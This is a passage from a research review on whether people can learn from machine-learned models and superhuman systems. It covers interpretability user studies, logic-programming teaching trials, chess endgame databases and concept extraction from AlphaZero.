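Like the pump operator who has memorised the two-of-three rule, the participants with the two-feature formula had a complete description of the model. Anyone who thought about the bathroom weight could have found the flaw, and the researchers used the weights to find it. Transparency therefore seems more useful to someone looking for errors than to someone working through a series of cases.

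Both remedies in the table take little effort. Asking overseers to commit to an answer before they see the machine's seems worth adopting widely, although the third experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that this step made the difference. The warning is harder to transfer to a superhuman system, because someone or something has to recognise which cases are unusual in a way that matters.

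### Feeling that one understands

Preferences and ratings are easier to collect than test scores but sometimes contradict them. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) had 231 online participants predict a trained agent's actions from a tree, a program or a text. On average, people with a tree answered over one more question correctly than people with either of two texts. Yet participants rated one of the texts as more useful than the tree. Those with little computer science experience did predict better with that text, getting about two more actions right than with the tree.

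Tests can also be too easy to reveal any difference. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants read an equation for lending or fraud decisions and three simplified versions of it. For every version, 92–100% of answers about the effect of a given condition were correct, but people found the simplified ones easier. Finance and risk staff preferred a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments, while AI researchers preferred points-based versions in 72%. Participants did not see how accurate the versions were, so the study did not measure how much accuracy people would give up for ease.

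People can feel that they understand a model much better than they actually do. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites work by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had seen explanations of a model felt that they understood it but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. Language models can now produce such explanations easily. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated visual explanations of AI models with and without an added explanation written by a language model. The added explanation raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust. Because both outcomes are ratings, the result doesn't show whether people learned anything about the models.

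Ratings can still be informative. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people rated rules as harder to use when the rules took them longer. But the researchers warn that online workers may simply like tasks they can finish quickly, because that raises their hourly pay.

People can predict a model's decisions well without being able to say what they know. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people predicted an AI's decisions after training with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of the data that supposedly drove each decision. The researchers varied how correct the heatmaps were. At 100% and 85% correctness, 14 and 17 people could name the feature behind the decisions, but at 70% and 55% only 4 and 2 could. With fully correct heatmaps, 12 of the 14 who named the feature also predicted at least 80% of decisions. Some people could predict decisions without naming the feature,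 and this mismatch seemed to grow as the heatmaps got worse. An overseer like this might do well alone but be unable to teach the skill to others.

### From lay participants to experts

Most participants in these experiments were online workers or students who spent an hour or less on an unfamiliar task. Piltaver and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons with more experienced readers. Data-mining experts were right 89% of the time on the hardest task, finding an unusual property, against 64% for students. The two groups did equally well at checking statements against a tree. A study of students alone can therefore underestimate how much people can learn from a tree, particularly on difficult questions. These experts knew about decision trees, however, and had no special knowledge of animals.

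Knowledge of the subject could help or hinder people in using rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson in which students found larger models easier to understand on a subject they knew (labour) and smaller ones easier on a subject they did not (contact lenses). An estate agent might spot a badly overpriced apartment at once, with or without seeing the model's weights. But an expert might also reject a correct rule because it contradicts their training, and a superhuman system's most valuable rules are the most likely to do so. Lage and colleagues wrote their tasks about aliens so that prior knowledge would not affect the results, which leaves this question open. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that domain experts might behave differently from their participants.

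Most of these tests also kept the rules or the model's answers on the screen, so they measured reading more than learning. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, however, some people may have learned the model's formula. Everyone gave their own estimate for each apartment before seeing the model's, and those who had been shown the two-feature formula on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's than the other groups did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that these people had learned the weights, and redesigned the experiment to prevent it.

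## Experiments that teach people a strategy learned by machine

Some participants in the apartment-pricing experiments may have learned the model's formula by accident. Other researchers set out to teach people what a machine has learned, using the comparison that Michie's ultra-strong grade requires. Most trials that make this comparison directly come from one group at Imperial College London and the University of Bamberg.

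### Measuring what an explanation adds

Ai expresses transfer as a formula that the group has used since:

$$\text{effect} = \text{mean score (taught from the theory)} - \text{mean score (examples only)}$$

The result depends heavily on the comparison group. Even a mediocre explanation looks good if the examples are nearly useless on their own, and no explanation can help much if people already answer almost everything correctly.

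The machine in these trials is an inductive logic programming system. It takes background facts and some examples, then searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. It produces readable rules directly, so they don't have to be extracted from a network, and on these small tasks the rules were also correct. The trials therefore isolate the last step, teaching a person to use a correct description.

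### The first demonstration

Muggleton and colleagues ran the first successful trial in 2016, with 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück. The students saw made-up chemical substances joined by two kinds of link, with examples of pairs that were and were not "exothermic". Under the hidden rule, a pair was exothermic if one substance led to the other in exactly two links, of either kind. This is the definition of a grandparent, with substances in place of people and the links in place of "father of" and "mother of".

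About half of the students (22) first tried to find the rule from the examples. Thirteen wrote something down, and only one was right. Muggleton and colleagues left that student out of the analysis. The other 21 got an average of 1.76 out of seven questions right. After reading four rules that a program had learned from the same examples, they got 5.24 right on a similar test. Practice can't explain most of this improvement, because the second group of 21 students, who did an unrelated task before going straight to the rules, scored 4.33, which is 2.57 points more than the first group scored with only the examples.

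This is a large effect, but the conditions favoured it. The students already knew Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would earn about 2.5 points. Students who had only the examples scored less than that, probably because many answered "don't know". Part of the gain may therefore come from a greater willingness to answer. Every student had also known the rule since childhood under another name.

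In a companion experiment, 78 students read rules for four family relations, some in ordinary words and some with meaningless labels. They answered seven questions about each relation and tried to name it.

| Relation | Mean score, named correctly | Mean score, named wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 5.75 | 3.08 |

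Students who recognised a familiar concept may not have needed to work through the rules. But students who were good at working through the rules may also have found the relations easier to name, as Muggleton and colleagues concede. Asking students to think of a name first did not raise their scores, which is some evidence against the idea that naming itself helps.

The ancestor results also suggest that a definition's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. Defining an ancestor takes at most four rules, while defining a great-grandparent takes up to eight, but the ancestor definition refers to itself, because an ancestor is either a parent or a parent of an ancestor. Fewer than half of the students could name the ancestor relation, and scores on it were the lowest of the four.

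### Help with one kind of move, harm with another

Ai and four co-authors moved from studying classification to studying strategy, starting with noughts and crosses. They ran three trials, with undergraduates at Imperial College, pupils at a German middle school and online workers, but found no consistent effect. They suspect that the adults already played too well to improve much and that the explanations overwhelmed the children.

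They disguised the game to remove the adults' head start. In the Island Game, two players take turns claiming nine territories spread over three islands. A player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets correspond exactly to the lines of noughts and crosses, but the resemblance is hard to see.

A program learned winning strategies by playing. The researchers had given it the concept of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Using this concept, it learned a rule for each distance from victory:

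| Moves needed to win | The program's rule, in words | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One | Make the move that completes a line | No significant effect |
| Two | Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none | Better play (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Make one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and choose it so that you can then make two pairs at once | Worse play (p = 0.005) |

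Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and were then tested on rotated or mirrored versions of the first 15. Everyone learned what a pair was and saw the correct answers during training. Only one group also saw text and pictures, based on the program's rules, that explained why a move was right or wrong. The researchers recruited 90 online workers and analysed results from 58 whose starting scores were neither very high nor very low, with 29 in each group.

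Each p-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least that large if the explanation had no effect. Three comparisons make a fluke more likely than one, so a common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by three. At that threshold, the harm is still significant but the benefit is not. This experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that explanations can hurt than that they can help.

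Few people could put what they had learned into words. Online workers who had seen the explanations described the two-move rule well in 2 of 37 answers, and those who had not seen them did so in 1 of 33. Nobody described the three-move rule well. Most questions were about moves that people had got wrong or hesitated over, so these figures probably understate what people knew.

### The cognitive window

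Ai explains the three results with a "cognitive window", which is related to Michie's human window but easier to measure. A machine-learned theory must meet two conditions to help people.

The first condition limits how much there is to learn. Ai assumes that people learn by searching through possible sets of rules, and that a theory does harm when it comes from a larger space of possibilities than they can search. The largest space a group can handle is

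$$B = m^{n} \times p^{(1+j)n}$$

where n is the number of rules that everyone in the group can take in, m is the number of permitted rule shapes, p is the number of concepts the rules can use, and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the Island Game, m is 4 and both p and j are 2, so each extra rule multiplies the space by 4 × 2³ = 32. The online workers' written answers covered at most two rules, which corresponds to about a thousand possibilities. The students' answers covered up to four, or about a million. The theory for three-move wins has seven rules, which makes about 34 billion.

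The second condition is that following a rule must take less effort than solving the problem without it, or the explanation can't help. Ai estimates effort by listing the steps a computer would take to run the rule and counting the symbols in them. A board position, for example, counts as ten symbols, one for each of the nine squares and one for the label that marks it as a board. The one-move rule fails this condition because it describes what people would do anyway. The two-move rule passes because counting pairs replaces looking ahead through the opponent's replies. An earlier program without the concept of a pair had to define a two-move win through those replies, which takes much more effort to apply.

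The two conditions predict that a rule that takes too much mental effort to apply will bring no benefit, while a theory that is too large will make people perform worse. Ai attributes the harm to people learning only part of a large theory and acting on that part. For example, someone who remembers only "make one pair" from the three-move rule will make many pairs that don't lead to a win.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the window is weaker than the good fit suggests. Ai estimated the first limit from what participants in the same experiment managed to write, so the harm from the three-move rule was not an independent test of it. Under the second condition, the one-move explanation should bring no benefit, but it could also fail to help because one-move wins are easy to spot.

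### Teaching the parts first

If seven rules are too many to learn at once, a teacher can start with a few of them. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tried this with sorting in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*. Participants put fruits in order of weight using a balance that compares two at a time. The machine had learned merge sort, which builds a long ordered row by repeatedly merging shorter ones. Its sorting program needs five rules from scratch, but only three if the machine already has a program for merging.

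The researchers recruited 124 online workers and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. Half learned merging before sorting, and the rest learned sorting first. Within each half, some people saw explanations of merging based on the machine's rules, while others saw only whether their answers were right. Nobody saw explanations of sorting.

People who learned merging first sorted better than those who began with sorting (p = 0.001). The published figures imply average scores of about 0.79 and 0.70, where 1 is a perfectly ordered row. Part of this gap may come from timing, since people who began with sorting had merging lessons between their sorting practice and the final test. Ai and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't rule out such effects.

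The explanations had no significant effect on either merging or sorting, although they may have changed how people sorted. Of the 20 people who learned merging first with explanations, 7 used something like quick sort, another efficient method, in practice, and 13 did in the test. Their quick-sort answers scored higher than their other answers (0.83 against 0.73). But the 20 people who learned merging first without explanations averaged about 0.83 overall, compared with about 0.75 for the group with explanations. The group without explanations also moved further towards merge sort, the machine's own method, with the number using it rising from 2 to 9. People can apparently adopt an efficient method after seeing an explanation and still score no better than people who never saw one.

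### Explanations written by language models

Turning a program's rules into good explanations takes an expert's time for every new task. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this work. The strategy to be taught was to find the one faulty part in a circuit by choosing the test that most evenly divides the parts that could be faulty. With eight such parts, a test that splits them four and four always leaves four, while one that splits them seven and one leaves more than six on average.

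An inductive logic programming system learned this strategy as a program. Two language models that specialise in code described the program in plain English, and a third combined their descriptions into one explanation. Three models scored the results, rating these explanations above the handwritten ones from the earlier game and sorting trials. The researchers then checked the top-scoring quarter by hand and picked one explanation for each of three lessons.

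In the human trial, 40 people studied the examples with feedback, 62 also read the explanations written by language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. All 144 then tried to choose the best first test in 15 problems about circuits, water pipes and ordered lists, which all reward the same strategy. In the preregistered analysis, the three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

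The judges' scores therefore did not indicate what people learned, and they were also an unreliable guide to whether an explanation was correct. The three judges gave scores of 6, 8 and 9 to an explanation based on counting the parts before and after a test point, a method that gives wrong answers when a circuit branches.

Length is one possible reason for the failure. The expert's text for the final lesson is 38 words long. It tells people to note the sizes of the two groups each test would create and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The language model's text is over 300 words long and introduces four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator". In Lage and colleagues' experiments, each newly defined concept took readers several extra seconds.

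The short explanations may have helped people who were already good at the task. Among the 56 people who did best on their first problem, those who read the experts' text beat the self-study group on circuits by 1.08 standard deviations, while those who read the language models' text did no better than the self-study group. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers classified people by a single problem, the groups averaged fewer than 20 people, and the analysis was exploratory. If the effect is real, the short explanations must have done little for everyone else, because the overall comparison showed no significant benefit.

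Language models may be more useful as stand-ins for learners than as judges. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 models adapted versions of five human studies and checked whether the models ranked types of explanation in the same order as people had. One of the studies taught people to predict blood alcohol levels. They scored 63.6% after learning from explanations of how a changed input would change the answer, 61.4% after causal explanations and 59.0% with no explanation.

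Across the five studies, all the models' results tended to agree with people's, but the agreement was often uncertain. In a study about improving a medical model, for example, only five of the 14 models reliably matched people's ranking. With three types of explanation, a random order would match the human one a sixth of the time. Kenny and colleagues recommend the method as a supplement to tests with people, which seems right for now.

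### Teaching less

Other researchers have had more success by selecting a small part of what the machine found. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) used a game in which players guide a monkey up a tree to collect rewards. Before choosing a path, they can pay a dollar to reveal the reward at any of 12 places. The game has over 16 million states of knowledge, far too many for a readable list of what to do in each.

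The researchers computed the best strategy, recorded 64 demonstrations of it and searched for a short description of a strategy that would earn nearly as much. Their algorithm can discard groups of demonstrations that are hard to describe in its vocabulary. In one version of the game, the largest rewards are at the top of the tree. Players who follow the resulting flowchart reveal the top places until they find the highest possible reward and then stop looking. This strategy performs almost as well as the best one. The researchers translated the flowcharts into plain questions by hand and revised the wording after pilot tests.

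In four experiments, people largely understood the flowcharts and made better decisions with them, and the flowcharts worked better than conventional training. However, players used the flowcharts during the game, so the results are stronger evidence that people could follow the strategy than that they had learned it. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) came closer to teaching by showing people demonstrations of machine-discovered strategies for much larger planning problems, and found that this improved their decisions.

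A single sentence of advice can be enough to improve people's decisions. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Hamsa Bastani (2021) had people manage a virtual kitchen and gave some of them a tip. An algorithm compared the workers' actions with the best policy and picked the tip that would do most to close the gap, giving more weight to actions with large consequences. In randomised experiments, these tips improved performance significantly more than tips chosen by simpler methods. The approach is similar to growing a tree where the learner is wrong and the network is right, which TREPAN did not do.

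Strategies learned from a machine can also pass from one generation of learners to the next. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), each generation of players learned from demonstrations by the one before. In populations that began with a machine's demonstrations, about 30% to 50% of the people in each generation described the best strategy in writing, although they never saw anyone else's written description. Almost nobody did in populations without a machine, except in one where people discovered the strategy themselves in the third generation and half of the next generation could then describe it. The strategy was therefore hard but possible for people to find on their own, which is probably the most favourable case for learning from a machine.

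### Five predictions

Most of these tasks were small, and people had solved many of them, such as defining "grandparent" and playing noughts and crosses, long before any machine did. Superhuman systems are a harder test of whether people can learn from machines. These experiments, together with the evidence on extraction and reading, support five predictions about what will happen when people try to learn from such systems.

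1. Only a small, selected part of a system's advantage will transfer. Rule sets have long tails, and the clearest successes in teaching came from one tip or one short strategy. This prediction fails if learners close most of the gap between themselves and the system.

2. Average agreement with the system will overstate how much people have learned, because it includes all the cases on which they agreed with the system before any teaching.

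3. A shared vocabulary will matter more than the choice of extraction algorithm. The concept of a pair made a two-move win teachable, and learning to merge made sorting easier. But the loan ontology that lacked credit history is a warning that a vocabulary people already know can leave out what the system has discovered. Teachers may therefore have to introduce a few new concepts and give people time to practise them.

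4. Machine-scored explanation quality will not predict learning. This rests mainly on the circuit trial, so it is less secure than the first two predictions. It covers scores that a model gives after reading an explanation, and simulated learners may turn out to do better.

5. Long explanations will help few learners and harm some. The evidence for harm is one significant result in one game, while longer explanations in other trials mostly made no difference. If the cognitive window is right, the people most at risk are those who remember a fragment of a long explanation and trust it. Experts should cope with longer explanations than novices can.

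## Chess experts who studied perfect endgame databases

Chess endgame databases were probably the first superhuman systems that experts made a sustained effort to learn from. They give perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left. If a person's judgment about who is winning differs from a correct database's result, the person is wrong. Researchers can also score every human move against the best one.

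### Working backwards from checkmate

A program that builds a database needs the rules of chess but no strategy. For king and rook against king, it works as follows:

1. List every arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark every position in which White has checkmated Black.
3. Mark every White-to-move position from which at least one move reaches a marked position.
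4. Mark every Black-to-move position from which all of Black's moves (there must be at least one) reach marked positions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, recording the round in which each position gets its mark, until a round adds nothing. White cannot force a win from the positions that remain.

Suppose the white king is on g6, the white rook on f1 and the black king on g8, with Black to move. The black king can only move to h8, and the rook then mates on f8. Step 3 marks the position with the black king on h8, and step 4 marks the one before it. In endings with more pieces, a capture leads to a smaller ending, so the program needs the smaller database first.

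Symmetry reduces the work of building a database. According to Michie and Hayes-Michie, rotating and reflecting the board leaves only 462 different placements of the two kings. Even so, Kenneth Thompson's database for two bishops against a knight covers about 121 million arrangements, or roughly 250 million positions counting which side is to move. A programming error could still make the database wrong, and the only check Michie and Hayes-Michie knew of was to build a second one from scratch and compare the two.

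Thompson computed this database at the suggestion of John Roycroft, who edited the endgame magazine *EG*. Players had assumed that the ending was generally a draw, partly because of a defensive formation that Kling and Horwitz described in 1851. In 1983, the database showed that the bishops win from all but a few positions. For any position, it gives the best moves and the number of moves still needed, but no reasons. Roycroft called this knowledge "inert but absolute".

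### Correct trees that experts could not read

In the late 1970s, Ross Quinlan tried to compress such data for the ending of rook against knight into decision trees. His program ID3, a forerunner of C4.5, grows a tree from a small sample of positions, finds positions the tree gets wrong, adds some of them to the sample and starts again. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, reports that Quinlan's trees ran five times as efficiently as the best descriptions written by people.

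Gaines, in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, quotes Quinlan's retelling of a case from Michie in which ID3 built a decision tree from every position in a chess ending. The tree was fast and always correct, but to chess experts it was "just a total blackout". Quinlan's studies used features that chess experts had supplied, such as the distance between two pieces, so familiar features evidently don't guarantee a readable tree.

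Part of the difficulty came from the tree format. Gaines took a 647-case problem from Quinlan's work and rewrote its solution as a default with exceptions. By default Black is safe, which covers 613 cases. In all of the other 34, Black's king and knight are in line with the rook, the rook bears on both, and some conditions on distances are met. The rewritten solution fits in one long sentence, whereas Gaines thought the original tree would be very tedious to put into words.

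### Letting an expert divide the problem

Alen Shapiro, working at Edinburgh on one of Michie's projects, tried to make the trees readable from the start. In his main test problem, White has a pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a rook. The task is to decide whether White can win with White to move. Players of international master standard find this difficult.

Shapiro started from the observation that experts are bad at stating their rules but good at choosing examples for an apprentice. In his method, structured induction, an expert splits the main question into smaller ones until each depends on no more than about seven features. The expert then gives examples for one of these smaller questions, and the ID3 algorithm builds a decision tree from them. When the tree makes mistakes, the expert adds more examples.

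The a7 problem became nine small trees. In Gaines's restatement, the top one says that White wins if the black rook can be captured safely. Otherwise White also wins unless at least one of these holds:

- A black piece controls the square where the pawn would become a queen.
- White is in stalemate.
- Black has a simple way to delay the new queen.
- Black has a good delayed skewer, an attack that drives the king aside and wins the piece behind it.

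The last two conditions have trees of their own. All nine trees together classify every legal position correctly, and they needed far fewer examples than a single large tree. Shapiro found the same with the easier ending of king and pawn against king:

| Ending | Legal positions | Examples for one large tree | Examples for structured trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and pawn against king, Black to move | 83,622 | 304 | 60 |
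| King and pawn on a7 against king and rook, White to move | 209,718 | 175 | 61 |

Shapiro also estimated how much of the solution came from the expert's structure. White wins 62% of the a7 positions, so a person who knows only this figure faces an uncertainty of 0.959 bits per position, slightly less than for a coin toss. The nine trees remove all of this uncertainty. When Shapiro gave ID3 the same 61 examples without the structure, 66 attempts produced trees that removed 0.151 bits on average. He attributed the remaining 0.808 bits, or 84% of the total, to the expert's division of the problem, but noted that ID3 may perform poorly with many features at once.

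Gaines's later result suggests that this figure depends heavily on the method. A program that learned rules with exceptions found a correct and similarly simple solution without being given the nine subproblems. It had all 3,196 distinct combinations of features to learn from instead of 61 examples. But it used the 36 features that Shapiro and the experts had defined, including advanced ones such as "special opposition pattern". So the division into subproblems seems replaceable, at least with more data and a better rule language. Neither experiment shows that a program could have succeeded without those features.

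Shapiro's trees are also a doubtful example of learning from a database. He had no database for the a7 ending at first, so fallible people supplied the classifications, and a database later served to check the result. The trees therefore contain largely human judgement, tidied up and corrected.

Shapiro did learn something, by his own account. He knew nothing about the a7 ending when he began, but he had a solution that was right on 99% of positions before he consulted any specialists. He later felt able to discuss the ending on equal terms with Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion. He turned the finished trees into a manual that he thought could clearly help students, though this was his opinion rather than a test result.

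Easy positions can inflate a score like 99%. Haworth and Velliste point out in *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks* that in 76% of White's wins with Black to move in king and pawn against king, White only needs to run the pawn up the board. Yet a player of master strength missed a win in this ending.

### Concepts that a program invents and a person names

Michie's group wanted programs to find the features too. They gave their program CIGOL, written by Stephen Muggleton, only the square each piece stands on and tried to have it learn which positions of king and rook against king are illegal.

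In one session, a user gave CIGOL two illegal positions in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other, with the white king on c4 and the black king on d5 in the first, and on c5 and d6 in the second. The user rejected CIGOL's generalisation that all positions with the kings on those two files and the rook in the same place were illegal. CIGOL then proposed a new relation, labelled "p39", that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6. The user recognised this useful grouping as a concept and named it "adjacent", a term a chess player would understand.

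This worked because the user already had the concept. Imperial College London's *Learning rules from chess databases* notes that learning systems which did well on practical tasks failed even on fairly simple chess problems. In the version of the illegal-positions problem that became a standard test, researchers give the program a table of which rows and columns are adjacent.

### Roycroft against the oracle

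Roycroft tried to learn from a database directly. He was a strong player, though below master level, and one of the world's leading endgame scholars. Researchers had already tested him on rook against knight, and he played every move perfectly. He chose two bishops against a knight for the new experiment because he expected it to be too complex for an unaided specialist to master. His account, *Expert Against Oracle* (1988), accompanies the report by Michie and Hayes-Michie.

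In the first part of the experiment, starting in October 1984, Roycroft prepared with minimal access to the database and recorded his thoughts in more than 200 pages. He then played ten winning positions against the database and won eight, at 38% of optimal efficiency. If efficiency means the fewest possible moves divided by the moves taken, he would need about 130 moves to win a position that can be won in 50. In the second part, he could consult the database as much as he liked before being tested again.

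After both parts of the experiment, Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that Roycroft could not master the entire ending but had achieved "at least partial mastery". The experiment failed as a search for a complete method, so it is fair to describe its success as limited. But Roycroft could already win most of his test positions before he had free access to the database, and he later told colleagues that *EG* was publishing detailed descriptions of how to win, which he credited to long interaction with the database.

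The database's own contribution is harder to establish. Eight wins out of ten left room for only two more, so any large improvement had to be in speed. Roycroft also had more practice by the second part, and nobody else studied the ending for as long without the database.

His description of one of the longest wins, which captures the knight on move 66, gives a better idea of what he had understood. He published it in 1983, before the test, and divided the play into five phases:

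| Phase | What happens | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White frees a trapped king or bishop | Up to 12 moves |
| 2 | White forces Black out of the centre, and Black sets up the Kling and Horwitz formation | 14 moves |
| 3 | White reaches one of only four known positions that drive the black king out for good | 8 moves |
| 4 | Black tries repeatedly to rebuild the formation and fails | Over 20 moves |
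| 5 | Black loses the knight | 12 moves |

The first three phases have clear goals, and the third is precise enough to memorise. Roycroft could say much less about the fourth and longest phase, which he called complex and fluid, with stretches of "excruciating slowness and mystery". A player using this description knows what to aim for until the formation breaks, and then has to find over 20 good moves with little guidance. That seems consistent with partial mastery and slow wins.

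### Thirteen masters and a queen

The project's next ending was queen against two bishops, which Michie and Hayes-Michie thought even less accessible to people. Roycroft sent 13 chess masters and analysts one perfectly played win of 71 moves and asked them to describe its main features. He enclosed his five phases as an example. Only three replied, and all asked to remain anonymous.

The three experts described the play differently. One found it very hard to understand and saw no phases, only recurring features such as sudden long moves by the queen. Another saw three phases, lasting 10, 33 and 28 moves, and compared the queen to a sheepdog driving the black pieces into a corner. The third put the boundaries around moves 5, 24 and 60, but then doubted whether the phases existed outside the minds of the people describing them.

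This last reply is the most thorough. It lists methods such as squeezing Black into giving ground and switching the direction of the queen's attack, and notes that all of them were already known. The master could not explain the order in which the computer used them, and suspected that it followed no pattern a player could learn. The most important lesson the master took from the computer was that the queen wins except against one known defensive formation. A player who knows this will keep trying to win where they might once have agreed to a draw.

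That is transfer of a kind, but of only one fact from a database of over 100 million entries. The test was also hard, since the masters received a single game and could not query the database as Roycroft had. The ten who did not answer may have been busy, although Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had awed them.

The project did not reach its final aim of building software that teaches such endings to experts. Its report ends with a much more modest plan to test whether teenagers who don't play chess could learn the illegal-positions concept from examples.

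### Nunn's books and ten goals for a mate

John Nunn, an English grandmaster and one of the 13 people Roycroft had written to, wrote three books explaining Thompson's databases. Published in 1992, 1994 and 1995, they analyse over twenty kinds of ending. Haworth and Velliste call them a prime example of what a person can do with a database, including correcting published analysis, finding new patterns and simplifying theory for use at the board. At the end of the third book, Nunn was confident that people would go on explaining endgames "in more human friendly terms".

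Nunn's work shows that one exceptional expert can learn a great deal from databases in several years. We can't infer from it how much his readers learned. Three years after the last book, Haworth and Velliste still called a simple, usable theory of an ending, if one existed, a "holy grail".

Guid, Možina and colleagues (2009), in *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases*, used a program to do part of this work. They chose the mate with king, bishop and knight against a lone king, which is notoriously difficult because White can force mate only in a corner of the bishop's colour, and the defending king heads for the other corners.

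In their method, argument-based machine learning, a program learns rules from the database and finds a position that the rules handle badly. A chess expert explains in ordinary chess terms what matters in that position, for example that the black king is now shut into a smaller area. The program then has to find rules consistent with this explanation, and the cycle repeats. The expert only has to comment on one position at a time, not state the whole strategy.

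The result was a list of ten goals in order of priority. Checkmate comes first, and lower goals include blocking the way to the wrong corner, pushing the king to the edge and bringing the knight closer. A player goes down the list and pursues the first goal achievable in the current position.

Following the goals takes longer than playing the database's moves, but there are moves to spare in this ending. With perfect play, mate takes at most 33 moves, and the rules normally allow 50 without a capture or pawn move before a player can claim a draw. The longest wins with two bishops against a knight exceed that limit even with perfect play, so a simplified plan for them would be of little use in a normal game.

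Three chess teachers judged the ten goals suitable for teaching. Guid and colleagues did not test whether students could use them to checkmate. The teachers probably know what students can follow, but their approval does not show that students would learn from the goals.

### What people gave up to get a usable description

In the cases that went well, people supplied the vocabulary. Kopec and other experts helped define Shapiro's features, Roycroft named the phases of his ending, and the expert working with Guid's program explained positions in terms that players already used. This fits the prediction that vocabulary matters more than the extraction algorithm. It also limits what these cases can show, because the descriptions were unlikely to include a concept that no chess player had thought of.

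People also gave up optimal play. Shapiro's trees determine whether White can win but not how quickly, and following the ten goals leads to slower mates. The third master saw no great loss in this, since players need "some organized procedure to which they can work". That is right for winning a game, but such a procedure would not help an overseer judge a system's stranger moves.

Most of the evidence about learning comes from Roycroft and from Shapiro's remarks about himself. Both were unusually motivated, and both helped produce the material they learned from, which is very different from reading a finished manual. Roycroft's results varied widely, from perfect play with rook against knight to partial mastery of two bishops against a knight. With one expert per ending, we can't separate the expert's limits from the difficulty of the ending.

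## Grandmasters taught concepts from AlphaZero

An endgame database stores only answers, so Roycroft and Nunn had to supply the concepts. AlphaZero chooses its chess moves with the help of a neural network, which may already contain concepts that researchers can extract. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for familiar concepts, such as having more material or keeping both bishops. They could read many of these accurately from the network's activations (the outputs of its units), although AlphaZero was never trained on human games.

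McGrath and colleagues also searched AlphaZero's network for patterns without naming them in advance. Press and Golubev (2026) note in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* that most of those in the later layers remain uninterpreted. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may hold chess knowledge that people lack, or familiar knowledge in a form that is harder to read.

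In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge in AlphaZero that was unfamiliar to humans and tried to teach it to four of the world's best chess players.

### Comparing good lines with worse ones

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. A search uses these outputs to explore continuations, ending with one preferred line of play and many worse ones. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if a concept explains the preference, the network's activations along the preferred line should differ consistently from those along the worse lines.

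The researchers started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. At that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. The right move in such positions probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training.

For each position, the researchers recorded the activations after every move of the preferred line and of several worse lines that branched off at different points. They skipped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally. They then looked for a concept vector v, a list of weights that gives the preferred line the higher score at every move while using as little total weight as possible:

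$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\ j \le \tilde{T}$$

Here z⁺ denotes the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ those of a worse line that branches off at step j. T is the length of the line, and T̃ is the last branching point considered. The objective minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero. If the preferred line is good because it avoids something, the inequality is reversed.

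Suppose a layer has only three units and each line lasts two moves. The printed formula would accept a vector of zeros, so this example also requires a gap of at least 1 between the scores.

| Move | Activations, preferred line | Activations, worse line | Score, preferred line | Score, worse line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 5, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3, 4, 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

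The smallest vector that works is (0, 0.5, 0). Its only nonzero entry is for the second unit, which is more active along the preferred line at both moves.

AlphaZero's layers have up to 16,384 units, so each vector has far more weights to adjust than inequalities to satisfy. A vector can therefore fit one position by chance and be meaningless in others. Schut and colleagues expected many of their vectors to be chance fits or to represent concepts that players already know, so they filtered them twice. They acknowledge that the method misses any concept that can't be expressed as a weighted sum of activations.

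### Filtering for teachability and novelty

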